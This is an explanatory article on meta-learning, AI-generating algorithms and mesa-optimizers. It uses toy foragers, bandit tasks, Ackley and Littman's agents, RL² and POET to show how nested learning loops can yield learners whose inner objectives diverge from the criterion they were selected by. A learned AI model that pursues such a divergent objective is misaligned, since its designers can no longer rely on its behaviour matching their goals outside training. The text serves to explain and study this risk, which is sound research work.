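# AI-generating algorithms and mesa-optimizers: how nested learning loops can produce learners with their own objectives

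## Two loops of learning and the two places where goals can diverge

In most machine learning, engineers choose a learning procedure, run it on data and keep the result. Some systems add a second, slower process that searches over the learning procedure itself. This process creates many learners, lets each learn for a while, scores their performance and keeps the high scorers. Biological evolution is the usual comparison, since it produced animals that learn. Because the search selects learners by their scores and not by what they pursue, a learner can score well for a very long time while pursuing something that only happened to correlate with the score.

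Much of the subject's present vocabulary comes from two 2019 papers. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed the AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which is meant to produce general AI by learning the architectures, the learning algorithms and the training environments. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the mesa-optimizer, a learned algorithm, such as a trained neural network, that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it.

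### Basic terms

An agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and observes what follows. Its policy is the rule that turns situations into actions, and its reward is a number it receives after each action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) illustrate this with a racing game in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The actions are steering, speed and braking, and the reward is 1 at the finish line and 0 everywhere else. Later reward counts for slightly less than earlier reward, so finishing sooner is worth more.

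A policy's parameters are its adjustable numbers, which in a neural network are the connection weights. Gradient descent computes which small change to the parameters would reduce the error, or increase the reward, fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones and discards the rest. It can use any score, whereas gradient descent needs one that changes smoothly as the parameters change. That is one reason Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, chose evolution to search over reward functions written as Python programs.

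### The two-loop formula

An ordinary learning algorithm is a function: experience goes in and a policy comes out. Meta-learning, which trains a system to become better at learning new tasks, treats that function as the thing to be learned. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the process that learns the function the outer loop, and the learned function the inner loop. In a slightly simplified notation, the outer loop looks for

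$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\big[\,F(\phi_M(\theta),\,M)\,\big]$$

$M$ is one environment or task, drawn from the distribution $p(M)$. The meta-parameters $\theta$ are whatever the outer loop controls. The inner loop starts from $\theta$, learns in $M$ for one lifetime, and ends with an agent whose parameters are $\phi_M(\theta)$. The outer criterion $F$ is this agent's score. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, and "arg max" is the $\theta$ that makes this average largest.

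$\theta$ may hold the starting weights of a network or, as in Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), the loss function, which measures the error that the inner agent learns to reduce. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same nesting with losses to minimise instead of scores to maximise. The inner loop fits parameters to the examples of one task, and the outer loop tunes the settings of the learning algorithm across a set of tasks.

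The outer loop is the slower one because it can score a reward function only after a lifetime of learning. In an experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) compared 3,240 reward functions, with each lifetime lasting 75,000 time steps. Running every function for just one lifetime would take 243 million steps. They also averaged each function's score over sampled environments, and repeated this for a range of learning settings to find the one that suited the function best.

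The details of $F$ also affect which learners the outer loop favours. Beck and colleagues let the outer criterion exclude the first few episodes of a lifetime, where an episode is one run at the task from start to finish. The outer loop can then favour learners that take risks early on, whereas it favours more careful ones if every step counts.

The formula leaves open how the inner loop learns. In many systems the inner loop has a maximisation of its own:

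$$\phi_M(\theta)\approx\arg\max_{\phi}\; R_{\theta}(\phi,\,M)$$

$R_\theta$ is the learning signal, the total reward that drives the inner loop's updates. The subscript indicates that the outer loop may have helped shape it. The equality is approximate because a real learner stops after a limited number of steps, usually short of the true maximum. The outer criterion, $F$, does not appear in this second line, so the inner loop does not have to compute it or even have access to it.

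### Criterion, signal and agent

There are three things to distinguish: the outer criterion, which is the score the outer loop selects by; the learning signal, which is the reward or loss the inner loop learns from; and the inner objective, which is what the resulting agent actually pursues. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis distinguish the criterion from the signal by separating the designer's goals from the agent's internal rewards, and they treat choosing those rewards as an optimisation problem.

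The criterion and the signal usually exist as explicit code or rules, which anyone with access can read. The inner objective is encoded in the trained parameters, so people have to infer it from the agent's behaviour or internal workings. Some agents may have no real objective, only habits that have worked before.

Goals can therefore diverge in two places. The criterion–signal gap occurs when the inner loop learns from something other than what the outer loop scores. If the trained agent then pursues something other than the signal it learned from, there is also a signal–agent gap, which can occur without the first. An agent that heads for food but keeps bumping into walls has neither gap, because its objective is right and it fails only through incompetence.

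### A forager with a sweet tooth

Suppose an outer loop selects simulated foragers by the energy they gather. Energy is hard to sense directly, so each forager learns from a reward that increases with the sweetness of its food. During training the only food is berries, each with 5 units of energy and 5 of sweetness. A forager that eats 20 berries in its lifetime collects 100 units of each. The learning signal matches the outer criterion exactly, so tests that use only berries cannot distinguish the two.

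Now a sweetener turns up, worth 9 units of sweetness and no energy at all. The forager still has time for 20 items.

| What the forager eats | Sweetness (learning signal) | Energy (outer criterion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 berries | 100 | 100 |
| 20 portions of sweetener | 180 | 0 |

A good learner switches to the sweetener. It gets a total sweetness of 180, the most possible from 20 items, but scores zero on the outer criterion. A worse learner that kept eating a few berries out of habit would score higher.

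The outer loop would not necessarily have found a forager that learns from energy itself. Suppose an organ for sensing energy uses 2 units per lifetime. In a world of berries, the energy-sensing forager nets 98 units and the sweetness-driven one nets 100, so selection favours the sweetness-driven forager. If the sweetener is present in a fraction $q$ of lifetimes, the sweetness-driven forager averages $100(1-q)$, and the energy-sensing forager does better only when $q$ exceeds 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the sweetness-driven forager still averages more, 99 to 98. The outer loop maximises an average over the environments it samples, so a rare disaster may have very little effect on which forager it selects.

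A different example illustrates the signal–agent gap. Suppose the forager has the energy sensor, so that signal and criterion agree everywhere, and all the training berries are red. The forager may learn to pursue energy or to pursue red things, and both policies earn the same reward in training. In a field of blue berries and red pebbles, the red-seeking forager fills up on pebbles and gets no energy and no reward. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the point with pictures of cats and dogs, where the rule "white means dog" happens to work on the training data. It notes that a mesa-optimizer's objective and the training loss only have to agree on that data.

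The two failures need different repairs. The pebble-eater's reward has dropped to nothing, so if it is still learning and still explores a little, its inner loop will eventually steer it back to berries. The sweetener-eater's reward has risen from 5 to 9 per item, so further learning strengthens the mistake. Only the outer loop can correct it, over many lifetimes in which many foragers starve. If the designers switch off learning once training ends, as they often do, the inner loop can't correct the pebble-eater either.

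### How outer loops come to choose a different signal

Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiment suggests that a more thorough search would not remove the criterion–signal gap. Their agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, the outer criterion, rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not increase fitness, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty.

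Many reward functions did better than the best one based on fitness alone, and all of them penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents rewarded too strongly for not being thirsty neglected food. A learner with only one lifetime to learn about its environment benefits from a reward signal for useful intermediate steps, even when those steps don't themselves count towards fitness.

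Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain why this happens in general in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The space of possible reward functions includes a direct copy of the fitness function, so the best reward function in that space can never do worse than the copy and will often do better. We should therefore expect a competent outer loop to produce a gap between its criterion and the learner's reward signal, at least when the learner has limited time and ability. The gap does no harm as long as the regularities behind it hold, which here means as long as thirst keeps the learner from eating.

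Outer loops also produce signals that look like plain mistakes. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) built agents similar to the forager above, which gained energy by eating and spent it by moving. Energy and age determined an agent's chance of dying, and energy also determined its chance of having offspring. Each agent inherited its parent's reward weights for food and movement, with random mutations, and learned from that fixed reward function throughout its life.

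A positive reward for food evolved reliably from random beginnings. The reward for movement evolved to be either slightly negative, which makes sense because movement uses energy, or strongly positive, which can make agents so active that they forage inefficiently. Rewards for movement were smaller when food was scarcer or when the experimenters moved it from time to time, while too much food stopped rewards from evolving at all. We would expect this if selection corrects a reward signal only as far as its errors reduce fitness. The simulation is simple, with only two weights to evolve, so it cannot show how often the same thing happens in richer systems.

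If an outer loop could rewrite the reward and then judge agents by that same reward, it could trivially succeed by giving every output the maximum reward. *Subjective functions* (2025) notes that methods for learning a loss function typically prevent this by tying the outer loop to an objective measure of task performance. *Habitats* uses a looser constraint. Language models write new reward programs, and a fresh policy trains on each one. A reward program and its policy survive only if the policy is the best in the population at that reward and also beats a policy that acts at random. This outer criterion tests whether a reward can be learned within the training budget and whether learning from it produces the strongest specialist, without specifying any task.

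### Systems without a middle layer

Not every system has a separate learning signal. Beck and colleagues contrast two well-known designs. In MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), $\theta$ is a set of starting weights. The inner loop takes one or a few gradient steps on the current task's reward, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the policy scores higher after those steps. The inner loop's signal is explicit, and in the basic version it is the same task reward that the outer loop uses, which leaves little room for a criterion–signal gap. But Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, note that the inner and outer objectives may differ, and describe a system whose outer loop learns reward functions for the inner loop to maximise.

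In the other design, RL² ("Fast RL via Slow RL"), no programmer writes the inner update rule. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each time step to the next. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the weights to raise total reward over a whole lifetime. Within a lifetime the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. The network receives its last action and last reward as inputs, and to score well across many tasks it must use them to identify the current task. Training therefore produces a learning procedure within the weights. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that this inner algorithm can keep learning when the weights are frozen, and can have very different properties from the algorithm that trained it.

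Without the middle layer, there is only one gap, between the outer criterion and the agent. The same is true of a large network that gradient descent trains in a single loop, such as a next-word predictor, if the network learns to run its own search. The training loss then serves as the outer criterion, and no one has specified a signal for the internal search.

This affects how well the forager among the pebbles can adapt. With a MAML-style inner loop, the missing reward feeds into an update rule that people chose, and that rule pushes the weights towards whatever does bring reward. An RL² forager receives the zero rewards only as one more input. Whether it gives up on red things depends on what the outer loop happened to build into its weights, and in training red things always brought reward. Beck and colleagues report more generally that, under specific conditions, MAML's policy-gradient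 step can learn even tasks from outside the training distribution, while RL² faces a hard generalisation problem on such tasks.

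## Learners and rewards found by search, 1987 to 2018

### Learning as a guide for evolution

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) used a very small simulation to show that learning can affect the course of evolution even though animals do not pass on what they learn to their offspring.

Each organism in the simulation was a network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the roughly one million possible settings was useful. For each connection, a gene made it present, made it absent, or left it open. In every learning trial, the organism set its open connections at random, and it stopped if it found the useful network. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, add that each organism had 1,000 trials in its lifetime and that organisms that needed fewer trials had higher fitness.

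An organism with ten connections correctly fixed and ten left open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial, so it finds the useful network in about 62 per cent of lifetimes. Without learning, the same ten correct genes would be worthless, because a network that is half right is no fitter than one that is all wrong. With learning, selection can favour correct genes long before any organism has all 20. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, evolution never solved the problem without learning, but with it needed far fewer than a million organisms.

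Over the generations, genes came to fix much of what earlier organisms had to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. The effect weakens as genes fix more connections. An organism with three connections left to learn needs only eight trials on average, so it gains little if genes fix those too.

Learning of this kind only works if the organism can tell when it has succeeded. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can start. They gave their organisms a perfect version of it, so the learning signal was identical to the outer criterion and the two could not diverge in the simulation.

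### Agents that inherit their goals

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1991) also let evolution determine how agents recognized success. Their agents lived on a grid with food, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the agent sensed and produced a number for how good the situation was. The agent inherited this network's weights, which stayed fixed for life. The action network chose one of four directions to move in. The agent also inherited this network's starting weights, but learning then changed them.

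The learning signal was the change in the evaluation from one step to the next:

$$r_t = E(x_t)-E(x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent senses at step $t$, and $E$ is its evaluation network. The agent became more likely to repeat a move in similar circumstances if the move led to a situation that $E$ rated higher, and less likely if the rating fell.

In Ackley and Littman's world, the outer criterion was whatever helped an agent leave descendants, and they did not write a fitness function. An agent with enough energy could reproduce, either by copying its genes with mutations or by mixing them with a neighbour's, and an agent that starved or met a predator died. The evaluation network could start out rating anything highly, including predators, and only selection could bring its ratings into line with survival.

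Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before extinction. Mitchell and Forrest report that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, followed closely by those with learning alone, and that those with evolution alone died out much sooner.

The original paper gave no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world with open code in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran each condition 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps each.

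| Agents with neural networks | Mean survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---:|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The conditions that Ackley and Littman compare come out in the same order. The cap of 2,000 steps probably hides part of the difference, since 12 per cent of the populations with both learning and evolution were still alive at that point, against 2 per cent of those with evolution only. But evolution alone did worse than no adaptation, and even worse than wandering at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps are too few for selection to make up for the damage from mutations.

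The large benefit from learning alone is also odd, because selection had never shaped those agents' goals. It was possibly because a run ended only when the last agent died, so a few agents with workable goals could keep a population going. The form of the policy mattered more than evolution did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, populations with learning and evolution lasted 202 steps longer, compared with a gain of only 61 steps from adding evolution to neural learners.

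### How good habits protect bad goals

In the longer original runs, Ackley and Littman also looked at how much the genes for approaching food varied across the population. Mitchell and Forrest report that early on, the genes that made nearness to food rewarding were nearly the same in every agent, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a Baldwin effect. At first, agents had to learn to approach food, which required the right goal. Once agents approached food from birth, they needed the goal less.

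Ackley and Littman used the term "shielding" for a related effect, in which inherited good behaviour can protect bad goals from selection. If agents are born with the right habits, a mutation that spoils their evaluation of food may do them very little harm. Selection against it is then weak, and such mutations can build up.

The protection is only partial, because the agent goes on learning. Suppose a mutation makes the agent evaluate being near food as slightly bad. The newborn agent still walks towards a plant out of inherited habit, but its evaluation falls with each step. The learning rule then makes those steps less likely, and the agent gradually unlearns the habit. A mutation that only makes the agent indifferent to food does less harm, because the evaluation then gives no reason to change the habit.

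How well a bad goal is protected should therefore depend on whether agents reproduce before learning spoils their behaviour. In the rebuilt world, agents can both reproduce and learn quickly. One plant fills an agent's energy store, which is enough to reproduce. After a bad move, the program repeats the correction until the network picks a different move, up to 20 times.

Shielding makes it hard to infer goals from behaviour. A population that feeds itself well may contain agents that value food, agents that are indifferent to it, and young agents that mildly dislike it. These differences would matter if the plants changed in a way that the inherited habits couldn't handle, because the agents would then have to learn again from whatever goals they had.

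### The optimal reward problem

Ackley and Littman let goals evolve but had no general account of which goals a search ought to find. Singh and colleagues supplied one in 2009, in the paper whose hungry and thirsty agents appeared earlier. They start from an agent $A$ with a fixed learning algorithm, a set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of reward functions it could have, and a distribution $\mathcal{E}$ of environments it might be born into. When the agent learns from reward function $r$ in environment $E$, the result is a history $h$ of everything that happened. The fitness function $F$ gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is

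$$r_A^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim\mathcal{E}}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A,\,r,\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

This is the two-loop formula in which the outer loop controls only the reward function. The subscript on $r_A^{*}$ shows that the best reward depends on the learner as well as on the fitness function, so two learners with the same fitness function and environments may need different rewards.

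The definition also separates what evolution should provide from what each agent should learn. Psychologists distinguish primary rewards, which are built in, from secondary rewards, which an animal comes to value because they predict primary ones. In Singh and colleagues' framework, the outer loop sets only the primary rewards. Their thirsty agents needed water in every world, and the best reward function reflected this. The water's location varied, so each agent had to learn it. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network, by contrast, judged situations directly, so Singh and colleagues class it as an evolved secondary reward.

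The second experiment by Singh and colleagues produced a stranger reward. The grid now contained two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box always held food. When the agent opened it, it stayed half-open for one time step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it in that step. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal raised fitness by one. The search covered 54,000 reward functions.

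In one version of the experiment, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. No agent could gain any fitness in the first 10,000 steps, whatever it did. These were the values of the best reward function:

| State of the agent and the boxes | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Not hungry, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 |
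| Hungry, any other state of the boxes | −0.05 |

An agent with this reward got some relief from opening a box, even an empty one, so it learned to open boxes during the half of its life when they were empty. When food arrived after step 10,000, it could immediately eat at nearly its full rate. Agents with the best reward based on fitness alone still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. Singh and colleagues compare the early box-opening to play and curiosity in animals.

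Someone who watched only the first half of the agent's life might conclude that it likes opening boxes, which would correctly describe its learning signal. The preference helps fitness only because boxes eventually contain food in every environment the outer loop sampled. In a world where food never came, the agent's reward would still favour opening boxes, and more learning would make it better at opening empty ones.

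### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

The agents in both experiments used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and the maximum is the estimate for the best action available in that situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount on later reward, $\gamma$, was 0.99.

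With unlimited experience, this form of Q-learning finds the best policy for whatever reward it is given. An agent whose reward reflected only fitness would therefore eventually learn that it has to drink before it can eat. But it would learn this slowly, because each update carries value back by only one step.

In a simplified case, the food is five moves from the water, all estimates start at zero, and the agent repeats one perfect trip: drink, move five times, eat. If only eating brings reward, the first trip raises only the estimate for eating, and the second raises the estimate for the last move before it. The estimate for drinking doesn't rise until the seventh trip, and then only slightly. The real agents faced a harder problem, because they had to find the route and thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step. Even an agent that went straight to the food had only about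 a 59 per cent chance ($0.9^5$) of arriving while it could still eat. A penalty for thirst avoids this delay, because drinking improves the agent's reward almost at once.

Singh and colleagues tried two kinds of reward based on fitness alone. One gave a positive reward when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise. The other allowed any two values, so hungry steps could have a small penalty. If the agent's life never ends, subtracting the same amount from every step's reward doesn't change which policy is best. The two kinds of reward can therefore express the same goal, yet the version with zeros did very badly, which shows even more clearly how much depends on the learner.

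Singh and colleagues suggest that exploration is the cause. The agent's estimates start close to zero. If ordinary steps carry a penalty, anything it has already tried soon looks worse than what it hasn't, so it tries something new. A reward of zero for ordinary steps doesn't create this incentive.

Sorg and colleagues call limits of this kind "boundedness" and argue that a well-designed internal reward can compensate for them. By this argument, a learner with unlimited experience and capacity would have little need for a reward other than the designer's own goal. A reward that suits a weak learner may not suit a stronger one, because it was chosen for the behavior it produced in the weak learner. The sweetness-driven forager, for example, did more damage to its own fitness as it learned better.

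### Ten pulls on a two-armed bandit

In 2016, two groups used an outer loop to shape the whole learning procedure, not just the reward function. A gambling game small enough to solve by hand shows why an outer loop would produce a learner at all.

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, or arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. In each lifetime, the better arm is picked at random, and the player gets ten pulls without knowing which arm it is.

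A player that always pulls the same arm has the good one half the time, so it earns 5 on average. Another player pulls one arm once, then uses that arm for all the remaining pulls if it won, or the other arm if it lost. Its first pull earns 0.5 on average. It then uses the good arm with probability 0.9, because the good arm wins the first pull with probability 0.9 and the bad arm loses it with probability 0.9. Each of the nine remaining pulls earns $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ on average, so the total is $0.5+9\times0.82=7.88$.

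An outer loop that selects by total reward will favour the second player, and it can get there gradually. Suppose the player always stays after a win on its first pull but switches after a loss only with probability $x$. Its average total is then

$$5+2.88\,x$$

A player that switches after 10 per cent of first losses averages about 5.29, slightly better than one that never switches. The outer loop can follow this slope from 5 to 7.88. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had no such slope without learning.

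The player can do better still, because a loss on one arm is as good evidence for the other arm as a win there would be. The best strategy counts each win for the arm the player pulled and each loss for the other, and always pulls the arm that is ahead. This earns about 8.38 on average, while a player that knew the better arm from the start would earn 9. The strategy requires remembering only one number, the lead of one arm over the other, and the player resets it at the start of every lifetime.

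If the left arm were always the good one, the outer loop would favour a player that always pulls left, which earns 9 without learning anything. Always pulling left also beats the rule of switching after a first loss if the left arm is the good one in more than 90 per cent of lifetimes, even when the player that follows the rule also starts on the left. An outer loop produces learners when its environments differ in ways that an agent can discover and use.

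### Fast learning inside a recurrent network

The recurrent design described earlier comes from Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, who trained networks on whole families of such tasks. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell had used the same principle for prediction in 2001. The network's memory is a list of numbers, its activations, which it updates at every step:

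$$m_t=f_\theta(m_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid m_t)$$

$m_t$ is the memory, $o_t$ is what the network observes, and $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are its last action and last reward. The weights $\theta$ determine both how the memory changes and how it turns into a choice of action. Training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a new task, for instance a bandit with new odds, and clears the network's memory.
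2. The network acts for one lifetime with its weights fixed.
3. The program records the total reward.
4. After a batch of lifetimes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the weights a little, so that choices that led to high totals become more likely.
5. The program draws new tasks and repeats the process many thousands of times.

At the start of training the weights are random, so the last reward has no useful effect on the next choice. Some lifetimes still include a switch after a loss, and these earn more reward on average. Step 4 strengthens the connections that made the memory register the loss and the choice depend on it. Over many batches, the network comes to carry something like the tally in its activations. Once trained, it identifies the better arm of a new bandit within a few pulls.

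When a task consists of several episodes, a network can use what it learned in one episode to do better in a later one only if its memory carries over. Duan and colleagues therefore cleared the memory only when the task changed. In one test, the network searched the same maze twice for a target. It usually took a shorter route the second time, although it sometimes seemed not to have retained the target's location.

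Duan and colleagues also tested their networks on bandits with up to 50 arms and 500 pulls, and compared them with strategies designed for such problems. The networks did about as well as these strategies when there were few pulls. On the largest problems they fell clearly behind the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for one standard version of the bandit problem. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it matched its performance. The network could therefore implement a better learning procedure than the one the outer loop had found. Such a search may produce a learner well short of the best one available, even by the outer loop's own criterion.

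Wang and colleagues looked more closely at the kind of learning that emerged. Networks trained on two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities always added up to 1 did better on such bandits than networks trained on bandits with unrelated arms. The first group had learned to use a result on one arm as information about the other, as the tally does.

Another of their tasks had eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount identified the best arm. A payout of 0.3, for example, meant the third arm. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, which would look like a poor choice on its own, and then went straight to the best one. This strategy earns about 20.6 on average, compared with 11 for trying the ordinary arms in turn and staying with the best one if it is found.

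Wang and colleagues also used a two-stage task that psychologists had designed to distinguish two ways of learning. Each first choice, A or B, usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other's. If an agent picks A, ends up by chance in the stage that normally follows B, and wins, a simple learner picks A again because it repeats whatever came before a win. A learner that takes account of how the stages connect picks B, because B is more likely to lead back to the stage where it won. The trained network behaved like the second learner, although the algorithm that trained it was of the simple kind.

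In 2018 Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that the brain works in a similar way. In their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex, and that network then learns quickly through changes in its activity. Other researchers kept using outer loops to search for update rules that stay outside the network, and by 2025 such searches had discovered complete reinforcement-learning rules.

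### Where the objective sits in a recurrent learner

An objective is much harder to locate in these networks than in Ackley and Littman's agents, where a separate network encodes it, or in Singh and colleagues' agents, where it is a short table of numbers. Once the weights are frozen, reward reaches the network only as one of its inputs.

Suppose someone tampered with the bandit so that the left arm gave no reward but the input still registered a win. A network that carries the tally would keep pulling left. We could equally describe it as pursuing the reward input or as looking for the better arm and being misled by false evidence. Both descriptions fit everything it did in training, where the input was always accurate. It may also have no objective at all, since keeping a tally and pulling the arm that is ahead are enough for the best possible score. Deciding between these descriptions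 requires testing what the network computes, which researchers have done mainly since 2019.

The learning procedure also relies on assumptions from the training tasks, and these can fail. The rule of switching for good after a first loss works well only if the good arm stays where it is. If the arms trade places after the fifth pull, a player following the rule earns 3.78 on average from the first five pulls. It is then on the wrong arm nine times out of ten and earns only 0.90 from the last five. Its total of 4.68 is lower than the 5 it would have earned without learning. A network that had learned this rule would make the same mistake in every such lifetime if its weights were frozen.

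## The 2019 proposal to let algorithms generate general AI

The networks in the bandit experiments became learners only because researchers gave them suitably varied tasks. The researchers also chose the type of network and the training algorithm. In May 2019 Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed leaving all three choices to an algorithm. His goal was general AI, which he defines roughly as AI at least as smart as humans.

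### Two routes to general AI

Clune describes a manual path to general AI, in which researchers first look for the parts an intelligent machine might need, such as forms of memory, ways of exploring and methods of planning, and later combine them. Most machine-learning papers introduce or refine one such part. Clune's partial list has more than fifty candidate parts, while notable attempts to combine parts had until then used about six to thirteen. A part may work well with some parts and badly with others, so combining them takes a lot of testing and debugging. Clune suggests that this might require a dedicated team on the scale of the Apollo programme.

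The AI-GA path replaces this work with a search, and one argument for it comes from the history of computer vision. Early researchers tried to program computers to see, which worked badly. They then wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let networks learn the whole system, and these networks performed better and suited more tasks. Clune expects learning to replace hand design in building learning systems too. But vision systems could learn from a clear score, such as the share of images labeled correctly, while general intelligence has no agreed score. This history is therefore better evidence that the parts of a general AI can be learned than that the whole can.

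Clune also argues that the approach has already worked once, because Darwinian evolution, a simple and unintelligent process, led from the first replicators to the human mind. This shows that a search can produce general intelligence, but evolution had a planet and billions of years. Clune accepts that nobody knows whether a version that needs less computation could run on the computers of the coming years. He still considers the AI-GA path more likely than the manual one to succeed first, though with high uncertainty.

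### Three things for the outer loop to change

Clune divides the research into three "pillars". The first two are the network's architecture and its learning algorithm, both of which the meta-parameters $\theta$ can include in the two-loop formula. The third changes the distribution of environments, $p(M)$, which is fixed in the formula.

The first pillar was the most developed in 2019. Automatic searches had already found architectures (arrangements of a network's layers and connections) that beat human designs on standard image-recognition tests. For the second pillar, Clune points to MAML and RL². The outer loop could also choose the learner's components, such as neurons that turn learning up or down elsewhere in the network. Clune and colleagues used such neurons to train a network on 600 tasks in a row while countering the usual tendency of new learning to overwrite the old.

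Clune considers the third pillar the hardest. The outer loop needs a separate criterion for choosing environments, because the score it uses for agents would favour environments in which any agent does well, such as an endless field of berries for the forager.

One option is to judge an environment by how well agents trained in it do on a fixed test. Clune and colleagues had trained a network to generate images for teaching another network to recognise handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, but the second network learned to read real digits four times faster from them than from real examples.

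Clune doubts that this would work for a target as distant as general AI. Selecting bacteria by their scores on an IQ test would be useless, because they would all score zero. Selecting for higher test scores can also lead away from the target. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food slightly faster would probably not have produced it.

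The alternative is an open-ended algorithm, which keeps producing new problems along with their solutions. Clune told Der Spiegel (2026) that such algorithms work much as scientists do. Proponents hope that general AI will eventually emerge as the solution to some of these problems, even though nobody specified it as the goal.

This still requires a rule for which new environments to keep, and Clune admits he has no answer. The most promising idea in the paper is to keep an environment if agents from earlier environments master it faster than agents that start from scratch, but still have something to learn there. The first condition is meant to ensure that the problems share some structure, and the second that they aren't repeats.

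Clune insists that an AI-GA is not an "evolutionary approach", because the outer loop can use gradient descent, reinforcement learning or another search method instead of evolution. Clune also avoids the label tactically, because many machine-learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods and might dismiss the idea unread. The first reason matters more for the question of goals, because an agent's goals can differ from the criterion used to select it, whichever search method the outer loop uses.

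### How POET builds its own obstacle courses

Clune's main example of the third pillar is POET, which he tested with Wang, Lehman and colleagues on a simulated two-legged walker in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). The walker has to cross a course that may contain gaps, tree stumps, stairs and rough ground. It earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body and using its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls. A small neural network controls its hips and knees.

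POET keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of one course and one agent that is learning to cross it. The list starts with flat ground and a network with random weights. The program then repeats these steps:

1. At intervals, it finds the courses on which the paired agent scores at least 200, which usually means that the agent can reach the end. It makes altered copies of them, for example with slightly wider gaps or taller stumps.
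2. It tries an existing agent on each copy. It throws out courses on which the agent scores below 50, as too hard, or above 300, as too easy. Among the rest it gives priority to the most novel.
3. It adds the chosen courses to the list, each with its own copy of an agent. When the list is full, at 20 pairs in the main experiment, the oldest courses drop out.
4. It improves every agent a little on its own course. To do this, it scores 512 slightly altered versions of the agent's weights and shifts the weights towards the versions that did well.
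5. Also at intervals, it tests the agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Step 5, the transfer, was essential. In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle forward on its knees. After 400 rounds, POET copied the course and added small stumps, and the copied agent kept tripping over them until it learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, this agent moved back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one and went on to score 349. Wang and colleagues also trained the kneeling agent alone on flat ground for 3,000 rounds, but it never stood up and reached only 309.

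Each of the three main runs made about 19,000 attempts to replace an agent in this way, and roughly half succeeded. When Wang and colleagues turned off transfers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class. Those courses had gaps at least twice as wide as those in a well-known hard version of the task, along with taller stumps and much rougher ground.

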